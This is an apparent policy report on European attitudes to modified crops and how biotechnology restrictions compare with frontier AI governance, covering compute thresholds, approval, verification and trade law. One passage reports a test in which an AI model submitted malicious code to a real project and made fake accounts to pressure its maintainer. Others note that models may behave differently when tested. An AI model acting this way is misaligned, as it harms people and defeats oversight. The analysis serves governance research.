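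The two groups also answered different questions. Vermonters said by telephone whether they supported or opposed genetically modified organisms in the food supply, while other Americans said online how concerned they were that genetically modified food was a health hazard. Kolodinsky and Lusk argue that this difference cancels out because each question stayed the same over time. That is reasonable if events change the answers to both questions in the same way, but people can become less worried about the health risks and still oppose the technology.

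The timing of the surveys matters even more, because much of the measured effect may be the end of a temporary peak. Opposition in Vermont peaked at 4.01 in March 2016, just before the labels appeared, and fell to 3.47 that November. By March 2017 it was back up to 3.72, close to its March 2014 level of 3.74. Concern in the rest of the country was exactly the same in March 2014 and March 2017.

The study is still good evidence against the idea that a plain label frightens people. Lusk had shared that fear, and Purdue University's *Ag economists* quotes him calling it "likely misplaced". It is less certain whether labels reassure people. The result is also hard to apply to Europe. Vermonters saw the words on food they had been eating for years, but few Europeans did, because manufacturers there mostly avoided ingredients that needed a label.

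### The British public debate of 2003

The British government sponsored a national debate called "GM Nation?" in the summer of 2003, before it decided whether to let farmers grow genetically modified crops commercially. *On evaluating the GM Nation?* (Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, 2006) reports that the government promised to consider the public's views along with those of its expert advisers. Anyone could attend a meeting or fill in a questionnaire, and the replies were overwhelmingly hostile to the crops.

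Respondents to the British public debate on modified crops chose to take part, and strong opponents had the most reason to do so. *Using Surveys in Public Participation Processes for Risk Decision Making* (Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues, 2005) checked for this bias by comparing more than 36,000 questionnaires with answers from a representative sample. The independent team that evaluated the debate concluded that it had overestimated the strength of feeling against modified crops, according to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004).

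The organisers had expected the problem and recruited separate discussion groups from the general public as a check. They argued, based on these groups, that ordinary people's values were not completely different from those of activists. Campbell and Townsend disputed this. According to the Open University, the organisers then put less weight on the claim and stressed that the groups showed how opinions developed. Members of the groups had become more worried as they learned more. Similarly, Eurobarometer found in 2010 that people who had discussed or read about genetically modified food were somewhat more uneasy about it than those who had not. Worried people may simply look for more information, but neither result suggests that familiarity alone would win people over.

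In March 2004 the government approved one weedkiller-tolerant maize in principle, with conditions, and Bayer, its developer, withdrew it within weeks. British support for genetically modified food fell by 11 points between 2002 and 2005. Support fell by more in Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, so the British debate is unlikely to have been the main cause.

### Opinion on gene-edited food

The share of Europeans reporting concern about genetically modified ingredients in food fell from 63% in 2005 to 27% in 2019, but the two surveys asked different questions. In 2005 people rated how worried they were about each risk, while in 2019 they picked the topics that concerned them most from a list. Someone fairly worried about modified food might not have picked it if pesticides worried them more. Ichim (2020) interpreted the fall as a sign of more favourable attitudes. Some of it may be real,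 but these figures cannot show how much.

In its 2022 and 2025 surveys, the EU's food safety agency kept asking people to pick their concerns from a list. In 2025, 39% picked pesticide residues, one point fewer than in 2022 (EFSA, 2025), and only 9% picked genome editing, according to Ingredients Network. Genome editing is evidently not a leading worry, but people picked only from topics they had heard of, so the other 91% do not necessarily approve of it.

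Polls on labels give a very different impression. An Ipsos survey for the Greens in the European Parliament found that 68% of people who had heard of the new techniques wanted food made with them labelled as GMOs (GMWatch). *Market research* (2026), from VLOG, which represents companies that sell food free of genetic modification, reports that most of the 1,057 people surveyed in Germany in April 2026 preferred food made without gene editing and expected labels. Slides in Buxel (2026), *Exploring future potential for Non GMO labelling*, show that the survey also included a text explaining that consumers would soon be unable to identify many such products from compulsory labels. Such a text makes people more likely to ask for labels. During the final negotiations on the EU law, a campaign group's Danish poll found that 82% opposed loosening the rules, but 84% did not know that their government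 supported doing so (Ekō's *Poll*).

Enough polls have found demand for labels to show that it is real, although the sponsors' wording of the questions probably inflates it. The 2026 law requires no label on food from the exempted plants, so most shoppers won't get the labels they say they want, and they may resent this if they learn about it from campaigners.

A Eurobarometer survey published in October 2026 found that 51% of Europeans had a negative view of "innovative" foods and 19% had a positive one (Bambridge-Sutton, 2026, *European consumers see potential in innovative foods*). The category combined gene-edited crops with cultivated meat and foods made by fermentation, so someone who disliked only the meat could have given a negative answer. The result is therefore weak evidence of how people will react to a gene-edited crop such as a blight-resistant potato.

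### Trust in the technology and trust in its regulators

People can distrust a product and still trust the officials who control it. The next table shows responses to the question about doing a good job for society. Each figure is the percentage who said yes minus the percentage who said no, leaving out people with no opinion.

| | 1999 | 2002 | 2005 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National government, for its regulations | +22 | +27 | +33 | +46 |
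| EU, for its laws | – | +48 | +42 | +56 |
| Industry, for its new products | −12 | +20 | +41 | +50 |

Confidence in all three was higher in 2010 than at the first measurement, while support for modified food fell. In France, the balance for industry rose from −35 to +52 between 1999 and 2010, but support for modified food dropped from 28% to 16%. The two trends are compatible because the confidence question covered biotechnology in general, including medicines. A French opponent of modified crops could also have thought her government was doing a good job because it kept them out.

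Strict regulation may have contributed to this recovery, but trust in industry rose most between 1999 and 2002, before the EU's new rules on approval and labelling applied. People may have felt protected by the freeze, which was in force then, or the memory of BSE may have faded. Later figures on food safety as a whole are also favourable. In 2025, 79% of people knew that the EU had common food safety rules, six percentage points more than in 2022, and trust in scientific expertise had grown, according to the Finnish Food Authority's *European awareness of food safety has increased*.

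EU law applied in every member state, so there is no similar group of countries without strict rules for comparison. At least in Austria and Denmark, opposition began before the freeze, so the freeze cannot have been its original cause. Elsewhere the freeze may have confirmed fears that people already had, but the partial recovery by 2002 makes a large effect unlikely. Strict rules may have helped people trust regulators, but most Europeans still did not want the food.

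## How frontier AI compares with the restricted biotechnologies

The most capable AI models need scarcer and more visible equipment than any of the restricted biotechnologies, which should make them easier to control. But they improve much faster, have more than a billion users and matter more to governments. Published comparisons draw different lessons for AI, partly because each relies on a different part of the biotechnology record.

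### Grotto's warning and Vermeer's three scenarios

Andrew Grotto's *Genetically Modified Organisms: A Precautionary Tale for AI Governance* treats the history of modified organisms as a warning for AI policymakers. Its opening description could fit either technology. The technology was developed with American public money and mostly by American companies. Most scientists and policymakers consider its products safe, but some commentators warn that careless or malicious uses could cause a planet-wide catastrophe.

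The European record supports much of this parallel. Governments blocked modified crops despite favourable scientific opinions, and the freeze became a trade dispute because American farmers and seed companies had so much at stake. The parallel is weaker on safety. As Vermeer notes, AI researchers and developers often point out the risks themselves, whereas the seed companies insisted that their crops were safe. A government that restricts AI can therefore cite the developers' own warnings.

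If dangerous AI needs large resources and equipment that governments can monitor, Vermeer would model its governance on that of nuclear technology, perhaps with an agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites. If AI poses little risk, governments could leave standards to private bodies, as they did with the internet. If dangerous AI is cheap to build, genetic engineering is the better model, because governments would have to rely more on researchers' shared norms.

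Vermeer also argues that a moratorium on AI research will probably fail unless people agree on the risks. Many who signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause ignored it. Asilomar fits his argument, because a small group of researchers there agreed on a narrow technical danger. But agreement on the main danger is not always enough. The UN cloning talks failed even though nearly every government wanted to ban cloned babies. Agreement is not always necessary either. The European freeze needed only a minority of governments with enough votes, and companies that could not sell without permission. Vermeer's condition therefore applies mainly to pauses that researchers keep voluntarily.

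He also excludes biological weapons from his comparison and classes genetic engineering as having no military use, at least at the time of Asilomar. The comparison therefore omits Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which is the most relevant case for anyone worried about secret military AI.

### Copying Australia's gene-technology regulator

In *Australia has led the way regulating gene technology for over 20 years*, University of Western Australia legal scholars Powles and Yusoff (2024) propose an AI regulator modelled on Australia's Office of the Gene Technology Regulator. In *Regulating High-Risk Technologies*, Yusoff (2025) sets out the full legal case, focusing on health.

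Australia's Gene Technology Act, in force since June 2001, prohibits anyone from making, breeding, supplying or possessing a GMO unless the activity is licensed, exempt, low-risk and notified, or permitted in an emergency. Routine molecular biology is exempt, but a company that wants to plant a new modified cotton outdoors needs a licence. The regulator assesses a product's risks but not its benefits, with advice from a technical committee, and consults the public before any release. A second committee advises on ethics and community concerns, and more than 200 accredited institutions have their own biosafety committees.

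Yusoff prefers this to the EU's AI Act, which aims to promote AI as well as protect people, applies mainly to finished products, and leaves much of the risk assessment to the companies. For example, he says the risk category of an app that estimates fertility from body temperature can depend on whether its maker intends it for conception or contraception.

Australia's experience supports the proposal in one important way. A single regulator decides on each application, so governments cannot deadlock over it as they do in the EU, and nearly all Australian cotton is now genetically modified. Powles and Yusoff also credit the system with protecting risk assessment from political influence. It did, but state governments could still block an approved crop. After the regulator licensed modified oilseed rape in 2003, several states stopped farmers from growing it for years to protect export markets.

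Like the EU's GMO law, the Australian law applies based on the technique used. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) uses the EU law to show the limits of such rules. Australia adapted sooner than the EU and does not treat the simplest gene edits as GMOs, according to ISAAA's *Report Highlights Gene Editing Regulations in Australia* (2024). But the government proposed the first major amendments to the Act itself only in late 2024, according to the law firm Mallesons in *Proposed modifications to the regulation of gene technology in Australia* (2024).

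The number of people involved is a harder problem. Powles and Yusoff argue that AI is not too widespread to license, since molecular biology is also widespread and the regulator exempts its routine uses. But a genetics laboratory has a known address and an accreditation to lose, while anyone with a phone can use an AI model that runs in another country. The Australian approach would work much better for licensing a few frontier developers than for licensing everyday uses, but most of those developers are outside Australia.

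Australia's 2025 National AI Plan relies on existing law and leaves AI harms to the regulators of each sector, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). The government chose not to create a regulator like the one for gene technology or pass an act like the EU's. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *From Algorithm to Biology* warns that this approach creates gaps and overlaps, with no single regulator in charge.

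### Visible buildings and hidden uses

In late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models. The best downloadable models come from Chinese companies and are some months behind. In 1974, recombinant DNA work was also limited to a few laboratories, but gene editing has since become cheap enough for ordinary university laboratories. Training a frontier model still takes a data centre that costs billions of dollars.

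A large AI data centre is hard to hide. *Huawei Horinger*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's directory of data centres, describes a site in Inner Mongolia owned by the Chinese company Huawei. From satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment and company disclosures, Epoch estimates that the site has as much computing capacity as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and uses 170 megawatts of power. By contrast, nobody can tell that a plant has been gene-edited by examining it if its DNA could have arisen by chance.

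Seeing a data center does not reveal what its owner uses it for. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its computing power unless sellers have to identify their customers. Biopreparat's civilian laboratories similarly hid its weapons work, but AI inspectors would at least know which buildings to visit.

### Models that improve faster than laws

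*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures AI progress by how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. This length doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours for public models, on a newer and harder set of tasks.

The EU took almost three years to pass its gene-editing law after the Commission proposed it. If the length of tasks that AI models can do kept doubling at the same rate, it would double ten times in three years, growing about a thousandfold by the time a comparable AI law passed. The rate may not hold, but even five doublings would be a 32-fold increase. European legislators had time that AI legislators will not have, because plant breeders have to wait for plants to grow.

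AI may also be speeding up its own development. The evaluation group METR assessed this in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to a summary by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI doing research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. By contrast, a seed company seeking EU approval must give its data to the EU's food safety agency.

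### Copies and users

A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers. But if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can copy them and nobody can get every copy back. Theft of the weights could cause the same problem. Vermeer finds a precedent in encryption software. The United States controlled exports of it for about two decades, but determined foreign users obtained strong encryption anyway, and American companies lost sales to foreign competitors.

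Gene drives are the nearest biological equivalent to a copied model, since nobody can recall a successful one. But a gene drive spreads by itself, while a copied model normally needs somebody to supply a computer. A copied model also falls behind newer ones, so defenders may have better tools by the time it is widely used, though this helps little if the harm comes soon after release.

AI differs most from genetically modified crops in what it offers its users. European shoppers lost little when supermarkets removed modified soybeans. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, and many of them would notice if a government removed the service. *Go Mobilize*, a 2023 study of what protests against modified crops could teach opponents of AI, notes that a ban on training future models would still leave today's models in use. People are less likely to miss a model that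 does not yet exist, so a limit on new training should meet less resistance than a limit on current services. Patients who hope better AI will find treatments might still object.

### Whether AI development would move

Much of the crop research that Europe lost had little reason to move, because it was meant for European farms. An AI developer, however, can train a model in one country and sell access to it almost anywhere, so a ban at home would give it a strong reason to continue abroad, though the supply of chips would limit where it could go.

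China has the strongest AI industry outside the United States but makes far fewer advanced chips. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia, the leading American chip designer, has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, as Huawei. Nvidia also gets nearly three times as much computing power from each unit of memory, so it could produce about 200 times as much computing power in total. By 2028 Epoch expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much memory and get nine times as much computing power from each unit, which would still give it about 100 times Huawei's total.

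China's total capacity is less far behind than this, because Chinese developers also use Western chips. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch expects them to keep preferring Western chips when they can get them, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unreliable. The gap between individual sites is also smaller. Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest, according to Epoch's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026).

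American export policy could quickly change how much computing power China has. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for export controls, calculates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Energy is less of an obstacle because China has plenty, although Huawei's chips use it less efficiently.

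Researchers can move abroad more easily than chips or power stations can. A stem cell scientist could leave California and continue the same work in Cambridge, and an AI researcher can take equally valuable knowledge abroad. But a frontier AI researcher also needs a large data centre, which may take years to build in the new country. The researcher could rent computing power over the internet sooner, unless the restriction covered remote use.

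The effect would therefore depend on who imposed the restriction. If the EU acted alone, it would displace little frontier training, because most of that already happens elsewhere. The German Marshall Fund's *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"* finds barriers to competitiveness at every stage of producing AI, not only in regulation, so looser European rules would not by themselves bring the work back. The United States could halt much more, since it has the leading companies and controls exports of the best chips. *Go Mobilize* considers the case of modified crops most informative for a temporary American pause. Chinese developers could reach today's frontier within months of such a pause, but their shortage of chips would make it harder to go much further.

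### Money, armies and observed harm

Governments see AI as a source of military power, which they never did with modified maize. This makes a pause harder to agree on, because each side fears that the other will use the time to get ahead. The amount of money involved also makes it harder. Worldwide sales of modified seed were $2.3 billion in 1999, according to *Go Mobilize*, while Epoch puts the cost of Horinger alone at $6.4 billion. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI deregulation sweeps both sides of the Atlantic* describes the United States and the EU loosening their rules to attract investment. During the dispute over modified crops, they moved in opposite directions.

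AI has also produced more evidence of harm than modified crops had when Europe froze approvals. People already use it to commit fraud and make fake sexual images. Evidence on the larger dangers comes mostly from tests. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its usual cyber safeguards. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted.

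No AI accident has yet killed large numbers of people, so governments trying to prevent a catastrophe must rely on forecasts and tests, as the scientists did in 1974. The case for precaution is stronger with AI than it was with modified crops that had been used safely for years, because each new model can do things that earlier ones could not.

### Public opinion

Powles and Yusoff reported in 2024 that AI, much like gene technology, worried more than 60% of Australians. In American polls from 2023, collected in *Go Mobilize*, about 45% of respondents thought AI could cause human extinction, and more than half would support pausing some development. But fewer than 0.5% called AI the most important political issue.

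More recent evidence comes from November 2026, when American voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Opponents mostly cited electricity bills, water and air pollution. Europe's coalition against modified crops also included people with little interest in toxicity, such as organic farmers, so AI's opponents don't all need to fear the same thing to get restrictions passed.

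### The closest match for each risk

Different AI risks resemble different biotechnologies, and each match has a weak point.

| AI risk | Closest biotechnology | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| An accident at a developer that wants to be careful | Recombinant DNA in the 1970s | AI developers face much stronger competition |
| Release of a dangerous model that anyone can copy | Gene drives | A copied model normally needs someone to run it |
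| A secret military programme | Biological weapons | Armies have more use for AI, but its data centres are easier to find |
| One person or small company ignoring a norm | Heritable genome editing | Misusing a downloaded model takes no clinic and few skills |
| Unsafe products for consumers | Modified food | AI products change after sale and give users direct benefits |

No biotechnology case is comparable to an AI system that works against the people trying to control it. A modified organism can escape or evolve resistance, but it cannot recognise a safety test and behave differently during it. The biotechnology cases also provide no precedent for a technology that speeds up research on its own successors. The people who wrote containment rules for bacteria assumed that an organism would be no more capable a year after a committee assessed it.

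### Whether such comparisons mislead

Some critics think these differences make such comparisons harmful. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) accepts that policymakers often learn from older frameworks, but describes an "analogy trap" in which borrowed ideas lead to contradictory AI policies. A commenter on the forum post *Efficacy of AI Activism* argues that AI is more like the railways. The commenter thinks the lessons from GMO restrictions are the wrong ones because no seed company could spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, and policymakers did not consider modified crops vital to competitiveness.

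*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology and answers similar objections to the comparison. Critics point out that AI has many uses, is digital and hard to detect, and comes largely from private developers. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the technologies differ, because it provides concepts, makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss and shows which policies would not work for AI.

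Her reply is convincing for warnings but weaker for predictions. The Biological Weapons Convention shows that a state can cheat for years on a treaty that has no inspectors, and this lesson holds whether or not software resembles anthrax. A claim that public protest will stop AI because it stopped modified maize does depend on a resemblance, and AI and maize differ in what users would lose and what governments want. Researchers may also treat every similarity and every difference as a lesson, so that no comparison can fail. They can avoid this by saying in advance which difference would make a precedent irrelevant. The European freeze would be irrelevant if a developer could reach its customers without a government's permission.

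## Which features could carry over to AI agreements

Six design features explain much of how the biotechnology restrictions turned out: what triggered them, who approved products, how they applied to outsiders, whether anyone checked compliance, how much they banned, and how they could end. Some would suit frontier AI with modest changes, but others would fail again or be too slow.

### Compute thresholds and capability tests

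The EU's GMO law regulated plants according to the technique used to make them, so from 2018 it required full approval for a gene-edited plant but exempted an identical one whose mutation was caused by a chemical. The nearest AI equivalent is a compute threshold, which covers any model trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) suggests licences for models trained with more than, for example, 10²⁴ operations, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.

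Legal scholars call a rule misspecified when it relies on a stand-in that stops matching what legislators care about. Compute is a stand-in for dangerous abilities. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds every year, then after two years a developer could match a 10²⁵-operation model with about 10²⁴ operations, well below the EU's threshold. A compute threshold would also miss abilities that a developer adds after training with little extra computation. A threshold based on compute alone would cover a very large model that only forecasts the weather.

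A capability test examines the model itself, for example by checking whether it can break into a well-defended network or guide a novice through making a pathogen. This product-based approach stays relevant as techniques change. But nobody can test a model before it exists, users may later draw out abilities that the test missed, and some models recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently.

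Compute works better as a trigger for regulation than gene editing did, because a large training run is hard to hide and the developer knows roughly how large it will be before it starts. The best arrangement is probably the one scientists chose at Asilomar, where the technique determined which experiments the rules covered and the organisms determined how strict the containment was. For AI, compute would determine which developers have to notify a regulator and submit to tests, and the test results would determine the restrictions. Trager and colleagues accept that the compute threshold would need adjusting over time. The AI Act lets the European Commission change its threshold without a new law, and an international agreement would need a similar provision.

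### Approval before release

European crop approvals stalled because national governments voted on each product, often without reaching a majority, and the Commission was slow to decide in their place. An international body whose members voted on each AI model would probably deadlock too, especially since some governments would be voting on their rivals' models. Governments could instead agree on a general standard and have a technical authority decide each case by a deadline. The EU's 2026 gene-editing law takes a similar approach to the simplest edited plants, letting governments object to a decision but not block it.

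Negotiators would also have to decide what happens if the authority misses its deadline. Under the Cartagena Protocol, a company that gets no answer may not ship. If silence counted as approval, an understaffed office could let a dangerous model through. As a compromise, a company with an overdue application could release the model to a small group of monitored customers while a second body took up to, say, 30 days to decide.

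The EU's food safety agency normally has six months to assess a crop. At the pace METR reported in November 2026, the length of tasks AI models can complete would roughly triple in that time. A company would have a much stronger model ready before the review of its previous one ended, so reviews of frontier models would have to take weeks.

For some risks, reviewing an AI model at release is too late. A modified maize plant in a greenhouse poses little risk before it is sold, but a company may use an unreleased model in its own research for months, and a thief could copy it. Trager and colleagues would require developers to submit their plans before training, including the data and hardware they intend to use. Approval could work for AI if the review began that early and governments did not vote on individual models, two conditions the European system did not meet.

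### Market access and certified jurisdictions

Exporters outside the Cartagena Protocol followed importers' rules when they had a valuable market to lose, as Canada's flax industry did in 2009. Trager and colleagues want to apply the same pressure through an International AI Organization. It would set minimum standards, check whether each country's regulator enforced them, and certify countries rather than companies. Participating countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. A country might have to write these trade restrictions into its law to keep its certificate.

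This last requirement addresses a common weakness of treaties. Punishing a violator normally takes political will, and each member would rather leave it to the others. Under the proposal, punishment would follow unless governments acted to stop it. Aviation already works partly this way. The US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines if that country's regulator falls short of international standards.

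Trager and colleagues cite two trends as evidence that such systems work. They report that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers rose many thousandfold, and that the share of countries complying with international standards against money laundering rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. But aircraft also improved greatly after 1944, and a country can comply with the standards without reducing money laundering, which is hard to measure.

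The scheme's main difficulty is that the United States and China are the leading AI producers as well as huge markets. If the United States stayed out, members would have to give up the best models or make an exception for them. Europe in effect made one for the modified soybeans it fed to livestock, because it had no adequate substitute. The scheme would also be hard to apply to ordinary goods. Nobody can tell by examining a car whether its designers used an uncertified model, so customs officers would depend on written records, as European inspectors do for refined maize oil.

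Small importing countries have little leverage alone. At a UN summit in Barbados in November 2026, the country's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that buyers should be able to cut off a model in an emergency as "a condition of the sale", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Barbados could hardly impose this condition alone, but a large group of buyers might. Making market access conditional should work well for holding companies to rules that the large economies have already agreed on, but it is much less likely to make the United States or China agree to them.

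### Verification

The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union violated it for years. Wasil and colleagues compare it with agreements that provide for inspections. START I, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, allowed inspectors to visit at short notice. It also let them stay permanently at certain sites, where they checked every vehicle large enough to hold an item the treaty limited. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention can visit any member state. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities, and its board can refer violations to the UN Security Council.

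Inspections did not guarantee compliance. Russia halted inspections under New START in 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty the next year. Syria used chemical weapons and failed to cooperate with inspectors. An opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002, and inspectors confirmed the violation afterwards.

Wasil and colleagues conclude that an AI agreement would need strong verification. In their cases, the first warning often came from outside the inspection system. Defectors revealed the extent of the Soviet weapons programme, and a journalist found He Jiankui's project. Protecting whistleblowers would therefore be an easy addition to any AI agreement, and it would not require governments to admit foreign inspectors.

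Most proposals for verifying AI agreements start with chips. Trager and colleagues suggest a registry of chip owners and a requirement that large data centres report customers who train frontier models. They also cite computer scientist Yonadav Shavit's method for checking what chips have been used for. The chips would occasionally record the state of the model during training, and the developer would keep a full account of how it trained the model. Inspectors could then test that account by rerunning a small part of the training and checking that it led from one recorded state to the next.

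The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would require advanced chips for export to have a way to confirm their location. One method is to time a chip's response to a signal sent from a known place. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that responds within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,500 kilometres of that place. Checking location could reveal smuggling, but not what the chip is computing.

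The most ambitious recent proposals would halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and verify that every country had stopped. Their supporters admit that verification could leak sensitive information. Trager and colleagues try to limit this by having national regulators inspect companies while the international body inspects only the regulators. This may work for countries that broadly trust one another, but China and the United States would each have to trust the other's regulator to report honestly on the companies it inspects.

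Of the six features, verification is the most promising for large training runs, because they need conspicuous data centres. It would work less well for models that people have already downloaded, and better algorithms would let a government cheat with fewer chips.

### Narrow and broad bans

Nearly every government at the United Nations supported a treaty against cloning babies, but a dispute over whether to ban all human cloning prevented it. By contrast, the narrow pause on recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 held.

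A narrow AI agreement might forbid governments from letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, or forbid companies from publishing the weights of a model that can help someone make a pandemic virus. A broad one might stop all training beyond the current frontier. Few governments would openly disagree with UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who told the Security Council in November 2026 that people must make the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

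Narrow bans are easier to agree on but can be harder to check. A ban on letting computers make military decisions would be hard to verify because satellites can't show whether a general or a computer made a decision. Inspectors checking a halt to large training runs could at least visit the buildings involved, but a halt that broad would also stop useful work, such as research on medicines. The best candidates for narrow bans are dangerous acts that leave evidence, such as publishing a model's weights. Everyone can see when a company has published them, and evaluators can test the model. But nobody can recall the copies, so the ban would have to deter the company from publishing.

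*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) describes a related trade-off between how many countries join an agreement and how much it requires of them. Negotiators weakened the 2015 Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the United States later left. In AI, more than 80 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, signed the New Delhi Declaration of February 2026, but MeriTalk describes it as non-binding. One remedy is to split a subject into separate treaties, so that powerful states can accept some and refuse others. This approach might have produced a treaty in the cloning talks.

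### Expiry, review and amendment

The 1974 pause had a stated condition for ending, and as evidence came in, officials relaxed the rules that had replaced it. The EU, however, did not revise its 2001 exemption for older plant mutations until 2026.

Treaties are usually slow to make and to change. Cihon and colleagues note that the Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. In 1947, tariff talks among 19 countries took eight months, but the round that began in 1986 involved 125 countries and took 91 months. To keep AI rules from becoming outdated, Cihon and colleagues suggest expiry dates, regular renegotiation and agreements that governments can extend piece by piece.

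Maritime law offers a faster way to amend technical rules. Under the main treaty on safety at sea, most technical amendments take effect on a set date unless objections come from more than a third of the member states or from states with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. An AI agreement could put its compute threshold and required tests in an annex with the same procedure. A government that did not reply would then be allowing a change rather than blocking it.

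Expiry dates need more care. If a limit lapses unless every government agrees to renew it, any one of them can end it. Requiring unanimous agreement to lift the limit instead would let any one government keep it in place forever. Renewal by a large majority would avoid both problems, but powerful states may refuse to let others outvote them.

Somebody also has to judge whether the condition for ending a pause has been met. In October 2025 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely, and strong public support. The letter did not specify who would decide whether that consensus existed. The UN's recommendation against sterile seeds had the same flaw, and governments have never lifted it. An AI agreement could copy the exit condition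 of the 1974 pause more successfully if it named the tests a developer had to pass and the body that would run them.

### Trade law for AI restrictions

A country that restricts foreign AI could face a complaint at the WTO, as the EU did over genetically modified crops. The agreement on health measures that governed most of that dispute would seldom apply to AI, because it covers risks such as pests, diseases and toxins. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade is more relevant for goods such as chips and robots. It lets governments set product rules for aims such as safety and national security, if the rules restrict trade no more than necessary. A rule that follows a relevant international standard is presumed to meet this condition. International standards for testing AI would therefore give some legal protection to national rules that follow them.

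Most people use AI over the internet, which probably makes it a service. Under the General Agreement on Trade in Services, a country's main duties to admit foreign suppliers apply only to the sectors it has listed. Most of these lists date from the 1990s and do not mention AI, but an old entry can have unexpected effects. In 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that the United States had opened its market to foreign gambling services, perhaps without meaning to, and that its ban on online betting amounted to a quota of zero. The Appellate Body accepted that the ban protected public morals, but the United States still lost because it had not shown that the ban also applied to domestic betting on horse races.

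Trager and colleagues argue that the WTO agreements on goods and services leave room for AI restrictions, since both have exceptions for measures needed to protect life or health. These exceptions do not permit arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination, and any scheme that certifies whole countries risks discriminating in this way. The United States once banned shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body found the ban discriminatory, partly because it excluded shrimp from uncertified countries even when the boat that caught them had used an approved device to let turtles escape. The United States then agreed to accept other countries' programmes if they were comparably effective, and in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised ban. An AI scheme would similarly have to accept different laws that achieved the same level of safety.

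Governments could also invoke the WTO's security exceptions, which let a member take action "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. For most trade outside arms and nuclear materials, this applies only in wartime or another "emergency in international relations". In 2019 a panel held that it could check whether such an emergency existed, but the United States maintains that each government decides for itself. Another exception covers duties under the UN Charter to maintain peace and security, so a Security Council resolution requiring limits on AI would provide a strong legal basis for trade restrictions. Any of the five permanent members could veto such a resolution.

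Even a clear breach might have no legal consequence. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of members. A government that loses before a panel can still appeal, and the ruling then has no effect while the appeal is pending. The EU, China, Canada, Japan and others have agreed to settle appeals among themselves by arbitration, but the United States has not joined them. If the United States complained about European AI rules, the losing side could prevent a binding ruling by appealing.

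The WTO has no working appeals body, which makes it easier to restrict AI but removes a protection against pressure from larger economies. Cihon and colleagues report that fear of breaking WTO rules led negotiators to leave trade measures out of environmental treaties. AI negotiators today have less reason to fear a WTO ruling than American tariffs, which President Trump threatened in August 2025 to impose on countries whose digital rules hurt American technology companies.

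### The accords of 2026

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed commitments with President Trump. They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether the models behave as intended) and to accept independent audits. The White House announced no way to enforce these commitments (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). In December the companies promised to hire auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026).

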